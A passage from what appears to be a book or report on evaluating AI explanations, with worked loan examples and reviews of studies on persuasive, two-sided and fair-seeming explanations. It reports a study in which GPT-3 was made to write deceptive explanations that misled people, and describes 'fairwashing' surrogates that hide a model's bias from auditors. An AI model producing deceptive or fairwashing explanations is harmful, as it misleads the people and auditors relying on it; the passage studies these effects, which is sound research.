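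Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, and three explanations of it, each a set of rules that reproduced more than 97% of the model's outputs. Two of the explanations could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with them. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

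| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

With only about ten students per version, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance. The difference appeared even though the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The other six students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one trusted it.

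The students only judged a model that they would have rejected if they had known its rules. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can persuade students to accept a bad model, but it does not show whether any of the explanations would have helped them tell a bad model from a good one.

### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

An evaluator can test this by using one method to explain both correct and incorrect outputs to people, then recording how often they accept each kind of output. An informative explanation widens the difference between the two acceptance rates, while a merely persuasive one raises both. Unlike measuring reliance rates, this test doesn't require people to decide alone first.

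Suppose the bank tries three explanations on comparable groups of officers, using old loans whose outcome it knows. The numbers are invented.

| What officers saw | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Reassuring explanation | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Revealing explanation | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Alarming explanation | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

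Only the revealing explanation helped officers tell when the AI system was right and when it was wrong. The reassuring explanation made them more willing to accept all of the system's outputs, and the alarming one made them less willing.

If half the outputs in the test are right, the officers' accuracy follows directly from the difference:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (right outputs accepted − wrong outputs accepted)

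This gives 70% for the revealing explanation and 60% for each of the other versions. But suppose 90% of the outputs are right, as they might be at work. Accuracy is then

0.9 × right outputs accepted + 0.1 × (1 − wrong outputs accepted)

The reassuring explanation now gives 80% accuracy and the revealing one 78%. A bank that measured only accuracy on ordinary cases would choose the explanation from which its officers learned nothing. The bank therefore needs to report both acceptance rates, along with the same rates for people who saw only the output.

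To judge whether explanations help people spot errors, we need to know how often people find them convincing when the prediction is right as well as when it is wrong. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers on people, reports that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The explanations helped them a great deal if the figure for right predictions was 95%, but not at all if it was also 60%.

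An evaluator also cannot replace the test with a score for how sensible explanations look. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats "persuasibility" as a separate quality. Researchers often score it by comparing an explanation with the parts of a picture or text that human annotators marked as important. According to the paper, this works badly on complicated tasks, where different groups of people may mark different parts. Even when annotators agree, an explanation of a wrong output can score well by highlighting all the parts they marked.

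### Asking a language model to be more persuasive

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, and a developer can make the argument more forceful by changing one sentence of the instructions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The model predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course, and was right roughly 70% of the time. It wrote a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive explanation for each prediction.

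The 320 participants each judged 20 cases. They saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one kind of explanation, and learned the correct answer after every case. The explanation condition had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive wording to make people less accurate. The explanation condition did affect reliance, measured as how often people followed the prediction (p = .03).

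People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, so the increase did not depend on stronger wording. The rate seemed to drop back when the wording became extreme, and the exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. People also took longer to respond after reading the extreme explanations.

The model was usually right, so following it more often, even blindly, should have made people somewhat more accurate. When 70% of predictions are right, accuracy stays the same only if people's acceptance of wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as their acceptance of right ones.

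An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues is broadly consistent with this. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people became less discerning. The paper reports no significance test for this pattern, and a p-value of .44 doesn't rule out a small gain in accuracy. The result still counts against using these explanations to improve decisions, since people had more to read and showed no detectable improvement.

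### Arguments for and against an answer

If a one-sided case persuades people too easily, adding the other side might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problems.

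Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, and a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

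The paper reports accuracy and recall, which here is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy

With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and accuracy 53.8%, so people accepted 0.609 + 1 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 58% for the one-sided explanation, 55% for the reasoning trace and 47% for the two-sided explanation. The paper also reports these rates directly, and some differ from the calculated ones by about a percentage point because its tables don't fully agree. This section uses the reported rates, along with the share of responses in which people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

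| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | Not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

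In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces were as accurate as people who saw two-sided explanations, at 60.4%. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw traces accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, which is the effect an informative explanation should have. Even the one-sided explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, although it also raised acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

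The paper also claims that, compared with seeing the answer alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones only with two-sided explanations. But its own figures show the same result for the summaries.

The significance tests don't support the abstract's claim, because Palod and colleagues compared each condition only with the two-sided explanation. People who saw the two-sided explanation judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), but this advantage is uncertain because the confidence interval for the raw difference of 7.3 percentage points runs from −2.6 to +17.0. People who saw the one-sided explanation accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw the two-sided one (p = .017). People who saw traces did not differ significantly from people who saw the two-sided explanation in accuracy (p = .933) or in acceptance of wrong answers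 (p = .139).

Palod and colleagues didn't test traces against the answer alone, which they would have needed to do to claim that traces don't inform. With 25 people per condition, such a test might have been inconclusive anyway. The confidence interval for the share of wrong answers people accepted with traces is wide, from 44.3% to 63.4%.

The helpfulness ratings are a better argument against one-sided explanations. People rated these explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model wrote them afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, so they can't have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

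People's ratings of the traces also suggest how a trace might inform them. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Palod and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of a good explanation, since people were reacting to poor text. But if traces tend to read badly when the answer is wrong, poor text can give readers a clue that an answer may be wrong. A one-sided explanation obscures that clue, because the model writing it has to support the answer whatever its quality.

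Two-sided explanations also have a weakness, because the model must argue against every answer, including the right ones. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying an actual mistake. A reader who can't follow the calculation may give that list as much weight as a real objection. People accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .114).

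### When people already know the answer

Arguments can also make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when they hear both sides. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to everyday questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" because bedrooms are quiet, and against it because many people share theirs.

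The questions came from two collections, one about social situations and one about general common sense. For each question, people rated the answer marked as correct and one wrong answer on how plausible they were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of answers shown with arguments and compared them with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw no arguments. The table shows the mean ratings.

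| Arguments shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered the ratings of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say only what is necessary, so when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may start to doubt it. Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of right answers much more than those of wrong ones.

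Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers, including the two-sided arguments that did well in the study by Palod and colleagues. The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on what people already know. On the exam problems, people who saw only the answer were close to guessing, so almost any relevant information could help. On everyday questions, they could already tell the answers apart, and the arguments mostly gave them reasons to doubt themselves.

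This evidence has limits. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study. The questions also have no strictly true answers, and a person who rates "bedroom" lower after remembering that many people share one may be thinking more carefully. The significance tests combined right and wrong answers, and on the social questions the effect of arguments in favour fell just short of significance (p = .069).

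### Explanations that set out to deceive

In the studies by Marusich and Palod, the wrong outputs were the models' own mistakes. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made an AI mislead people on purpose. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements, so that each headline or statement had one honest explanation and one deceptive one.

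The 1,192 participants, all from the United States, rated how true 20 statements seemed. After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. An explanation that persuades people more when it is wrong than when it is right is worse than one that persuades equally in both cases.

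Part of this advantage may come from people's initial beliefs. If someone already leans towards the truth, an honest explanation has less room to change their rating than a deceptive one. At least one of the trivia items is mislabelled. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation moved towards the truth. This error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

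Danry and colleagues found that neither trust in AI nor a test of how well people resist their first intuition reliably predicted who would be misled. The logic of an explanation mattered more. People found an explanation less credible when the verdict would not have followed from it even had it been true. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help against some deceptive explanations but not against the letter to A. "The bank refuses people with short credit histories, and yours is short" is a valid argument, but its first premise is false, and A can't discover that by examining the logic.

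### When persuasion is legitimate

Herman asks when it is unethical to manipulate an explanation so that it persuades better, and leaves the question open. The case for allowing persuasion is strongest when a warning is correct. Suppose the bank's system correctly flags a payslip as forged when an officer is about to approve a loan based on it. If the officer reads and understands the explanation but still approves the loan, the warning has failed, and more forceful wording might have prevented the loss.

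Whether such wording is worthwhile depends on how often the warnings are right and on what the mistakes cost. If it makes officers heed right and wrong warnings more often by the same amount, it pays when

share of warnings that are right × saving from heeding a right one > share that are wrong × cost of heeding a wrong one

If 95% of the warnings are correct, persuading people to heed them does more good than harm unless heeding a false alarm does more than 19 times the harm that heeding a correct warning prevents. That is very unlikely if heeding a warning only means phoning the applicant's employer. If 60% are correct, the limit is 1.5 times, which could easily be exceeded if heeding a false alarm means refusing an honest applicant.

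The calculation includes only costs and savings, so a false explanation that worked would also pass. The bank can avoid this by following Herman's two steps. It first decides on the explanation's content and checks that it is true of the system, then works on the wording. "The employer named on this payslip closed in 2019" is persuasive because it is relevant and the officer can check it. An invented statistic about fraud might work just as well the first time, but officers who found out would have good reason to ignore the next warning.

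It also matters whose interests the persuasion serves. The officer and the bank both want to avoid paying out on a forged payslip, and the officer would presumably be glad to have been stopped. The false letter serves only the bank and may keep A from correcting an error. The bank could defend forceful wording in a letter about an appeal deadline, because A would want to know the deadline and could confirm it.

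Even a justified warning needs the test on right and wrong outputs. Officers who follow every warning because of its wording depend entirely on the system's accuracy. If forgers change their methods and the share of correct warnings falls from 95% to 60%, the explanations will still sound just as convincing. The bank therefore has to keep checking a sample of the warnings against the facts, and tone down the wording if too many are false.

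## Fairness as a measure: looking fair, revealing unfairness and leading to fairer decisions

An explanation can also persuade people that a system is fair. Most of the students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment accepted a model that used race when its explanation left race out and named facts they approved of. A developer could report that result as a gain in fairness, because the word covers at least four different claims about an explanation:

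- It makes people rate the system as fair.
- It helps people judge correctly whether the system is fair by a stated standard.
- It is as accurate and useful for one group of people as for another.
- It leads people to make fairer decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation achieved the first of these by preventing the second, so an evaluator has to test each claim separately.

### A gap that no refusal letter shows

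Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, all with an income of 45 and a debt of 15. Half have returned to work after caring for a child or relative. Applicants with one year in the job score 45 − 15 + 5 = 35, and the bank refuses them. Those with four years score 45 − 15 + 20 = 50, and the bank approves them.

| Group | One year in job | Four years in job | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning from care work | 60 | 40 | 40% |
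| Everyone else | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The bank sends 80 refusal letters, each giving short tenure as the reason. The letters are all true, but none shows that one group's approval rate is half the other's. Someone who collected all 80 would still have to find out which of the refused applicants had done care work and how many people with care work had applied in total. Even the full formula doesn't show the gap, because it doesn't include information about who applies.

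Whether the gap is unfair depends on the standard. **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates for all groups, and the loan model's rates differ by 40 percentage points. **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants, here those who would repay. If all 200 applicants would repay, the rates are again 40% and 80%, so the model fails. If only those with four years in the job would repay, the model approves every qualified applicant in both groups, so it passes.

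Both standards have weaknesses, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. A bank could reach demographic parity by approving people who don't qualify. It could satisfy equal opportunity and still lend to far fewer people from one group.

Another standard, applied to individuals, counts a decision as discriminatory if changing only a protected characteristic, such as race, would change the decision. If the law protected people returning from care work, the loan model would still pass this test, because it has no feature for care work. The model therefore passes this standard but fails another, and the bank can't tell whether the model provides equal opportunity without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Evaluators have to name the standard before they can say whether an explanation helped people judge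 fairness correctly.

### Why the same decision can seem fairer

Psychologists who study how people react to decisions distinguish several kinds of justice. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, and procedural justice concerns how the decision was made. *Informational justice* concerns whether the explanation is candid, thorough and suited to the person's needs. The false letter about credit history isn't candid, but a questionnaire can only measure how candid an explanation seems.

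Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how four styles of explanation affect these perceptions. The first listed how strongly each feature counted for or against the person, the second gave counterfactuals, the third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics about people in the same categories, such as age or occupation.

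In one online experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or had frozen a bank account. Each person saw explanations in only one of four styles, or no explanations. Ratings differed significantly between the styles only on whether the process was fair in the loan cases (p = .046) and whether the system had considered appropriate factors (p = .001).

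In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style of explanation. The style now affected how people rated the process and the factors, for both loans and insurance. Explanations based on a past customer received the lowest ratings, most consistently when compared with counterfactual explanations.

A developer who tested the styles side by side could therefore find that one did clearly better, even though the choice would make little difference to applicants who receive only one letter. The past-customer style may also have done worse for a poor reason. All the systems in these cases judged people by what others had done, but describing one past customer makes this especially obvious. One of the 19 people whom Binns and colleagues interviewed objected that one employee's bad performance didn't mean the next would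 perform badly too.

Some interviewees accepted a refusal more readily when the explanation offered an alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan. A letter telling people returning from care work that two years in the job would have been enough for approval might seem fair for the same reason, although it would leave the approval rate at 40%. Binns and colleagues invented their cases and explanations, so they could measure how fair the decisions seemed but not whether those impressions were right.

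A small pilot study with a real model shows how much perceptions can change while the model stays the same. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, trained a random forest on home loan decisions and showed 58 people two applicants it had refused. One group saw only the applicant's features, a second also saw which features mattered most to the model, and a third saw three counterfactuals as well. The table gives average ratings out of five.

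| Information shown | Understandable | Fair process | Fair information | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3.17 | 3.28 | 2.79 | 2.92 |
| Features and their importance | 3.87 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Features, importance and counterfactuals | 4.12 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.83 |

All four ratings were significantly higher in the last row than in the first, though the difference for fair process was no longer significant once Schoeffer and colleagues accounted for participants' gender. The higher rating for information is reasonable, because people in the last group received more of it. The process was identical for everyone, so its higher fairness rating would be warranted only if the extra information revealed something good about the model.

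Many participants approved of the automated system, and one thought it was fair because "everybody is judged according to the same rules". The tenure rule also applies to everyone, but it produces approval rates of 40% and 80%.

An informative explanation should sometimes make a system seem less fair. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people judged hiring decisions more unfair when the explanation said the system had discriminated by gender than when it cited the applicant's experience or when they saw no explanation. A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), describes a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an outcome was unequal and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal.

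### Do fairness ratings follow the facts?

An evaluator can test whether an explanation reveals unfairness by showing people fair and unfair cases and checking whether their ratings differ. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) did this with COMPAS records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to the news organisation ProPublica, it often overestimated this risk for Black defendants.

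Dodge and colleagues trained their own simple model on some of these records, with race as one of the features. They then altered the data to reduce racial bias and trained the model again. Its weight on race fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means race has no effect.

They recruited 160 online workers in the US and assigned each worker one of the two models and one of the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues had used, this time generated from the model. Each worker saw predictions and explanations for six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. For two of the six defendants, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

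On average, people rated the less biased model as fairer, and they rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than those that didn't. Local explanations widened the gap between these two kinds of prediction. The gap was significantly larger with counterfactual explanations, which stated that a defendant would have got the opposite prediction had he been white, than with the global list of feature weights (p = .02). It was also larger than with statistics about groups, but that difference was less certain (p = .07).

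People's opinions about using race as a feature affected what they did with this information. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral, and they didn't rate the original model as less fair than the improved one. They may have understood the explanation but disagreed that it revealed a problem. People who already approved of using machine learning for such decisions gave even higher fairness ratings when they saw global explanations.

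However, people may have given lower ratings to the predictions that race could reverse because those predictions looked uncertain, not because race had affected them. The original model was only 52% confident in these predictions on average, and some of the explanations showed this uncertainty, for example by giving the percentage of matching past defendants who had reoffended. An evaluator could separate the two causes by including uncertain predictions that don't depend on race. It would also help to ask a question with a correct answer, such as "Would the prediction have been different if this defendant had been white?"

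The counterfactual style exposed the problem because race was a feature of the model. For an applicant back from care work with one year in the job, the same method would show that an income of 50, a debt of 10 or two years in the job would have led to approval. It could not mention care work, because care work is not a feature of the model. The bank needs to give an auditor the table of approval rates by group, which is a simple global explanation.

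### Explanations that are truer for some groups than for others

A surrogate can hide such a gap. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues gave the name "fairwashing" to making an unfair model look fair, and showed how to automate it. Their program searches many simple rule-based models for one that closely imitates the original but treats groups more equally. The original model's owner can then present that surrogate as the explanation.

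With two groups of 100, the surrogate would have to disagree with the loan model about at least 40 of the 200 applicants to approve the same share of both groups. It could match at most 80% of the model's decisions, and an auditor might notice the mismatch.

Hiding the gap is much easier when one group is small. Suppose only ten of the 200 applicants have returned from care work. The model approves four of them (40%) and 152 of the other 190 (80%). A surrogate that approves four more of the ten shows a rate of 80% for both groups. It still agrees with the model on 196 of the 200 applicants (98%), but on only six of the ten in the small group.

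An auditor should therefore ask how well the surrogate agrees with the model in each group, not only overall. Large differences between groups can also arise without any intention to deceive. In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues tested four popular explanation methods on data from finance, health care, university admissions and criminal justice, and found that the explanations matched the models significantly less well for some groups than for others. If a bank used such a method, refused applicants in one group would more often get a false reason.

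Explanations can be equally true for two groups but more useful to one of them. Advice to complete two years in the job, for example, is less useful to people who may have to leave work again to care for a parent. No test of faithfulness covers this, so the bank would have to ask people from both groups whether they could act on the advice.

Readers also differ in how much they already know. In the home loan pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues, people with more knowledge and experience of AI rated the information as fairer (r = .52). This doesn't prove that they understood it better, but it is a reason to report understanding test results separately for different kinds of reader.

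### From suspicion to fairer decisions

Loan officers who see that a model is unfair may overrule it in the wrong cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found that explanations that highlight features influenced how fair people thought the AI was, and that this perception was related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people recognise which recommendations were correct, so they did not produce appropriate reliance.

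*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university news article by Gallaga about the research, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Overrides like these can still change how equally a bank treats groups. Suppose its officers distrust the loan model and approve a random half of the people it refuses. Approvals rise from 40% to 70% among people returning from care work and from 80% to 90% among everyone else, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, even though the officers have learned nothing about who would repay. If they overruled half of the refusals outside the care group and none within it, the rates would be 40% and 90%, and the gap would grow to 50 points.

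Deciding loan applications by coin toss would satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity, apart from chance variation, but it would be a terrible lending policy. Evaluators therefore have to report the accuracy of people's decisions as well as the gap between groups.

Daish and colleagues directly tested whether an explanation of an AI's bias makes people's decisions fairer. They asked 48 people in the US to grant or deny parole to offenders. The sample had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and copied each one across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so that neither sex nor ethnicity was correlated with reoffending. A participant who treated the groups differently could not be responding to a real difference in risk.

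Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order varied between participants. The recommendations were right half the time for every group. The chart showed how biased the AI was overall, against whom, and how much each feature contributed.

Daish and colleagues calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between men and women and between Black and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the average gap that an unbiased judge who is right 60% of the time would show by chance, and isn't from the paper.

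| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex | Gap by ethnicity | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced sex and ethnic bias compared with unaided judgement. They found similar reductions in most of their other measures, including the gaps in how often people denied parole. They describe the improvement in fairness over the balanced AI advice as marginal in the abstract but significant in the conclusion.

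The last column of the table casts doubt on even the larger claim. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four men and four women. If they get three of the men and two of the women right, the gap is 25 points, although the groups differ by only one case. With 32 decisions, one case makes a difference of about six points. Because the measure doesn't record the direction of a gap, these chance differences don't cancel out when the researchers average them over 48 people. The gaps would therefore shrink from one condition to the next even if nobody was biased and the charts had no effect.

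Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the study and found that the variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the chance figures, which fall almost exactly as the reported gaps do. The study would have been much more convincing with the same number of decisions in every condition.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The paper reports that people's denials of parole became more accurate, with the average share of correct denials rising from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the charts. But half the candidates had reoffended and people were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all the denials made alone must have been correct. The 45% figure is presumably lower because it averages over individuals, some of whom denied parole to very few or none of their eight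 candidates.

The charts also didn't describe a real model. The researchers used a random number generator to produce their contents, showing high bias for half the recommendations and low bias for the other half. This let them control what people saw, but it left the charts with no true information that could have improved a decision. If the charts did make people fairer, they probably did so by reminding them that bias was possible. Daish and colleagues argue that varying the order of the conditions rules this out. This does prevent practice from favouring one condition, but a chart about bias still draws attention to bias whenever it is on the screen.

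The study therefore can't show that a faithful explanation of a biased model leads to fairer decisions. To test this, a bank could give comparable groups of officers the same number of cases and the same advice. One group would see a true chart, another a chart with random contents, and a third a single sentence warning that the system may be biased. If the true chart led to no fairer decisions than the sentence, the bank could use the sentence and spare its officers some effort. In the study, the charts lowered the average score on a standard usability scale from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

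### What people count as fair

People don't always mean equal treatment by a statistical standard when they talk about fairness. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, recruited largely through a university's computer science mailing lists, student residences and data science groups. Participants rated the fairness of systems for detecting cancer in two unnamed racial groups.

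In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both groups, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the difference between 88% and 78%.

When participants had no information about separate models, or when those models were equally accurate, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to judge the system that kept this difference as fairer. They accepted a difference more easily if they attributed it to one group's cancers being harder to detect, and less easily if they blamed biased or unbalanced data.

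This is a little surprising, because a system with 88% accuracy for both groups would leave nobody worse off. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible. The survey also dates from the winter of 2023–24, and people with this much technical background may think about accuracy differently from patients.

Still, the result suggests that auditors who see approval rates of 40% and 80% will want to know what causes the gap. They might accept it if people with one year in the job default more often, but would be less likely to if the bank's old records contained too few people returning from care work for the model to learn how well they repay. The table of approval rates doesn't show which of these is the cause, so the bank should add repayment rates by tenure for each group and state how many people each rate is based on.

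Applicants may care less about such group comparisons than auditors do. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in six features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

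| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants clearly valued having an explanation, and they valued it about as much when the system made many errors as when it made few. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value fair procedures partly for their own sake, not only as a way to correct mistakes. But participants saw only the words "Meaningful explanation", not an actual explanation, so the study measured how much the promise of one appealed to them. They also chose the system they would prefer to face, which may not be the one they considered fairest.

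The bias audit came last, although it is the only item in the table designed to find a gap like the one between 40% and 80%. This preference is understandable, because an applicant back from care work who wins a review gets the loan, while an audit may help only people who apply after the bank has changed its rule. But a bank that offered only what individual applicants wanted most could explain all 80 refusals truthfully and review each one on request without discovering that 60 of them had gone to the same group.

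## Choosing among global, local and counterfactual explanations

The bank's 80 truthful letters didn't reveal the gap because each one explained why the bank refused one applicant, while the auditor wanted to know which applicants the model refuses. Anyone choosing among global, local and counterfactual explanations should therefore start with what the person who needs the explanation is asking.

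### Matching explanations to questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a "question bank" of what people ask about AI systems. They first worked out which questions existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories the researchers had drawn up.

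Six of the categories are about how a model behaves. The table applies them to the loan model.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Global | Income minus debt, plus five points for each of the first four years in the job; 40 is enough |
| Why this output? | Local | Compared with the average applicant, A lost 10 points on tenure, 8 on income and 5 on debt |
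| Why not another output? | Local or counterfactual, with a named comparison | A's colleague, who got the loan, has the same income and debt but 15 more points for tenure |
| What if something changed? | The model's output for a changed input | With a debt of 10, A would score 37, which is still a refusal |
| What should I change? | Counterfactual | Three years in the job would have been enough |
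| What can change without affecting the output? | A rule or range around one case | The colleague could owe up to 22 and still get the loan |

The other three categories cover questions about the training data, the meaning of the output and the system's performance, which none of the three kinds of explanation answers. For example, an auditor who asks whether the bank's old records included enough people returning from care work needs facts about those records.

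People can also ask the same question for different reasons. Users of one tool that predicts late deliveries asked why a delivery would be late because the answer determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. An applicant may likewise ask "Why?" to find a mistake in the file or to plan another application, and these purposes call for different answers.

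The question bank is limited as evidence because it records what designers remembered about users, and because nobody tested whether each method answered its question. Liao and colleagues matched methods to questions by reading the literature, and four other experts reviewed the matches.

In the follow-up paper *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) proposed that product teams collect users' questions first and base both the design and the evaluation on them. An evaluator can then test whether an explanation answers the user's question. For example, if a user asked what to change to get a different result, the evaluator checks whether the user can now name a change that would work.

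Later question banks are longer. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) list 112 questions covering everything from the data to the quality of the finished model. They sort users into three groups, none of which includes an applicant like A: data scientists, data analysts, and experts in the subject, who use a system's outputs to make decisions.

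### A score and a decision need different answers

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" is asking about a decision, but feature attributions often explain the score behind it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) argues that this can mislead people, because a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, and the weights alone don't show whether or how a feature affects it.

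The two refused applicants, A and B, illustrate the second problem. Both charts show −5 for debt, because each applicant's debt lowers their score by five points more than an average debt would. With an average debt of 10, B would score 30 − 10 + 20 = 40 and be approved, but A would still be refused.

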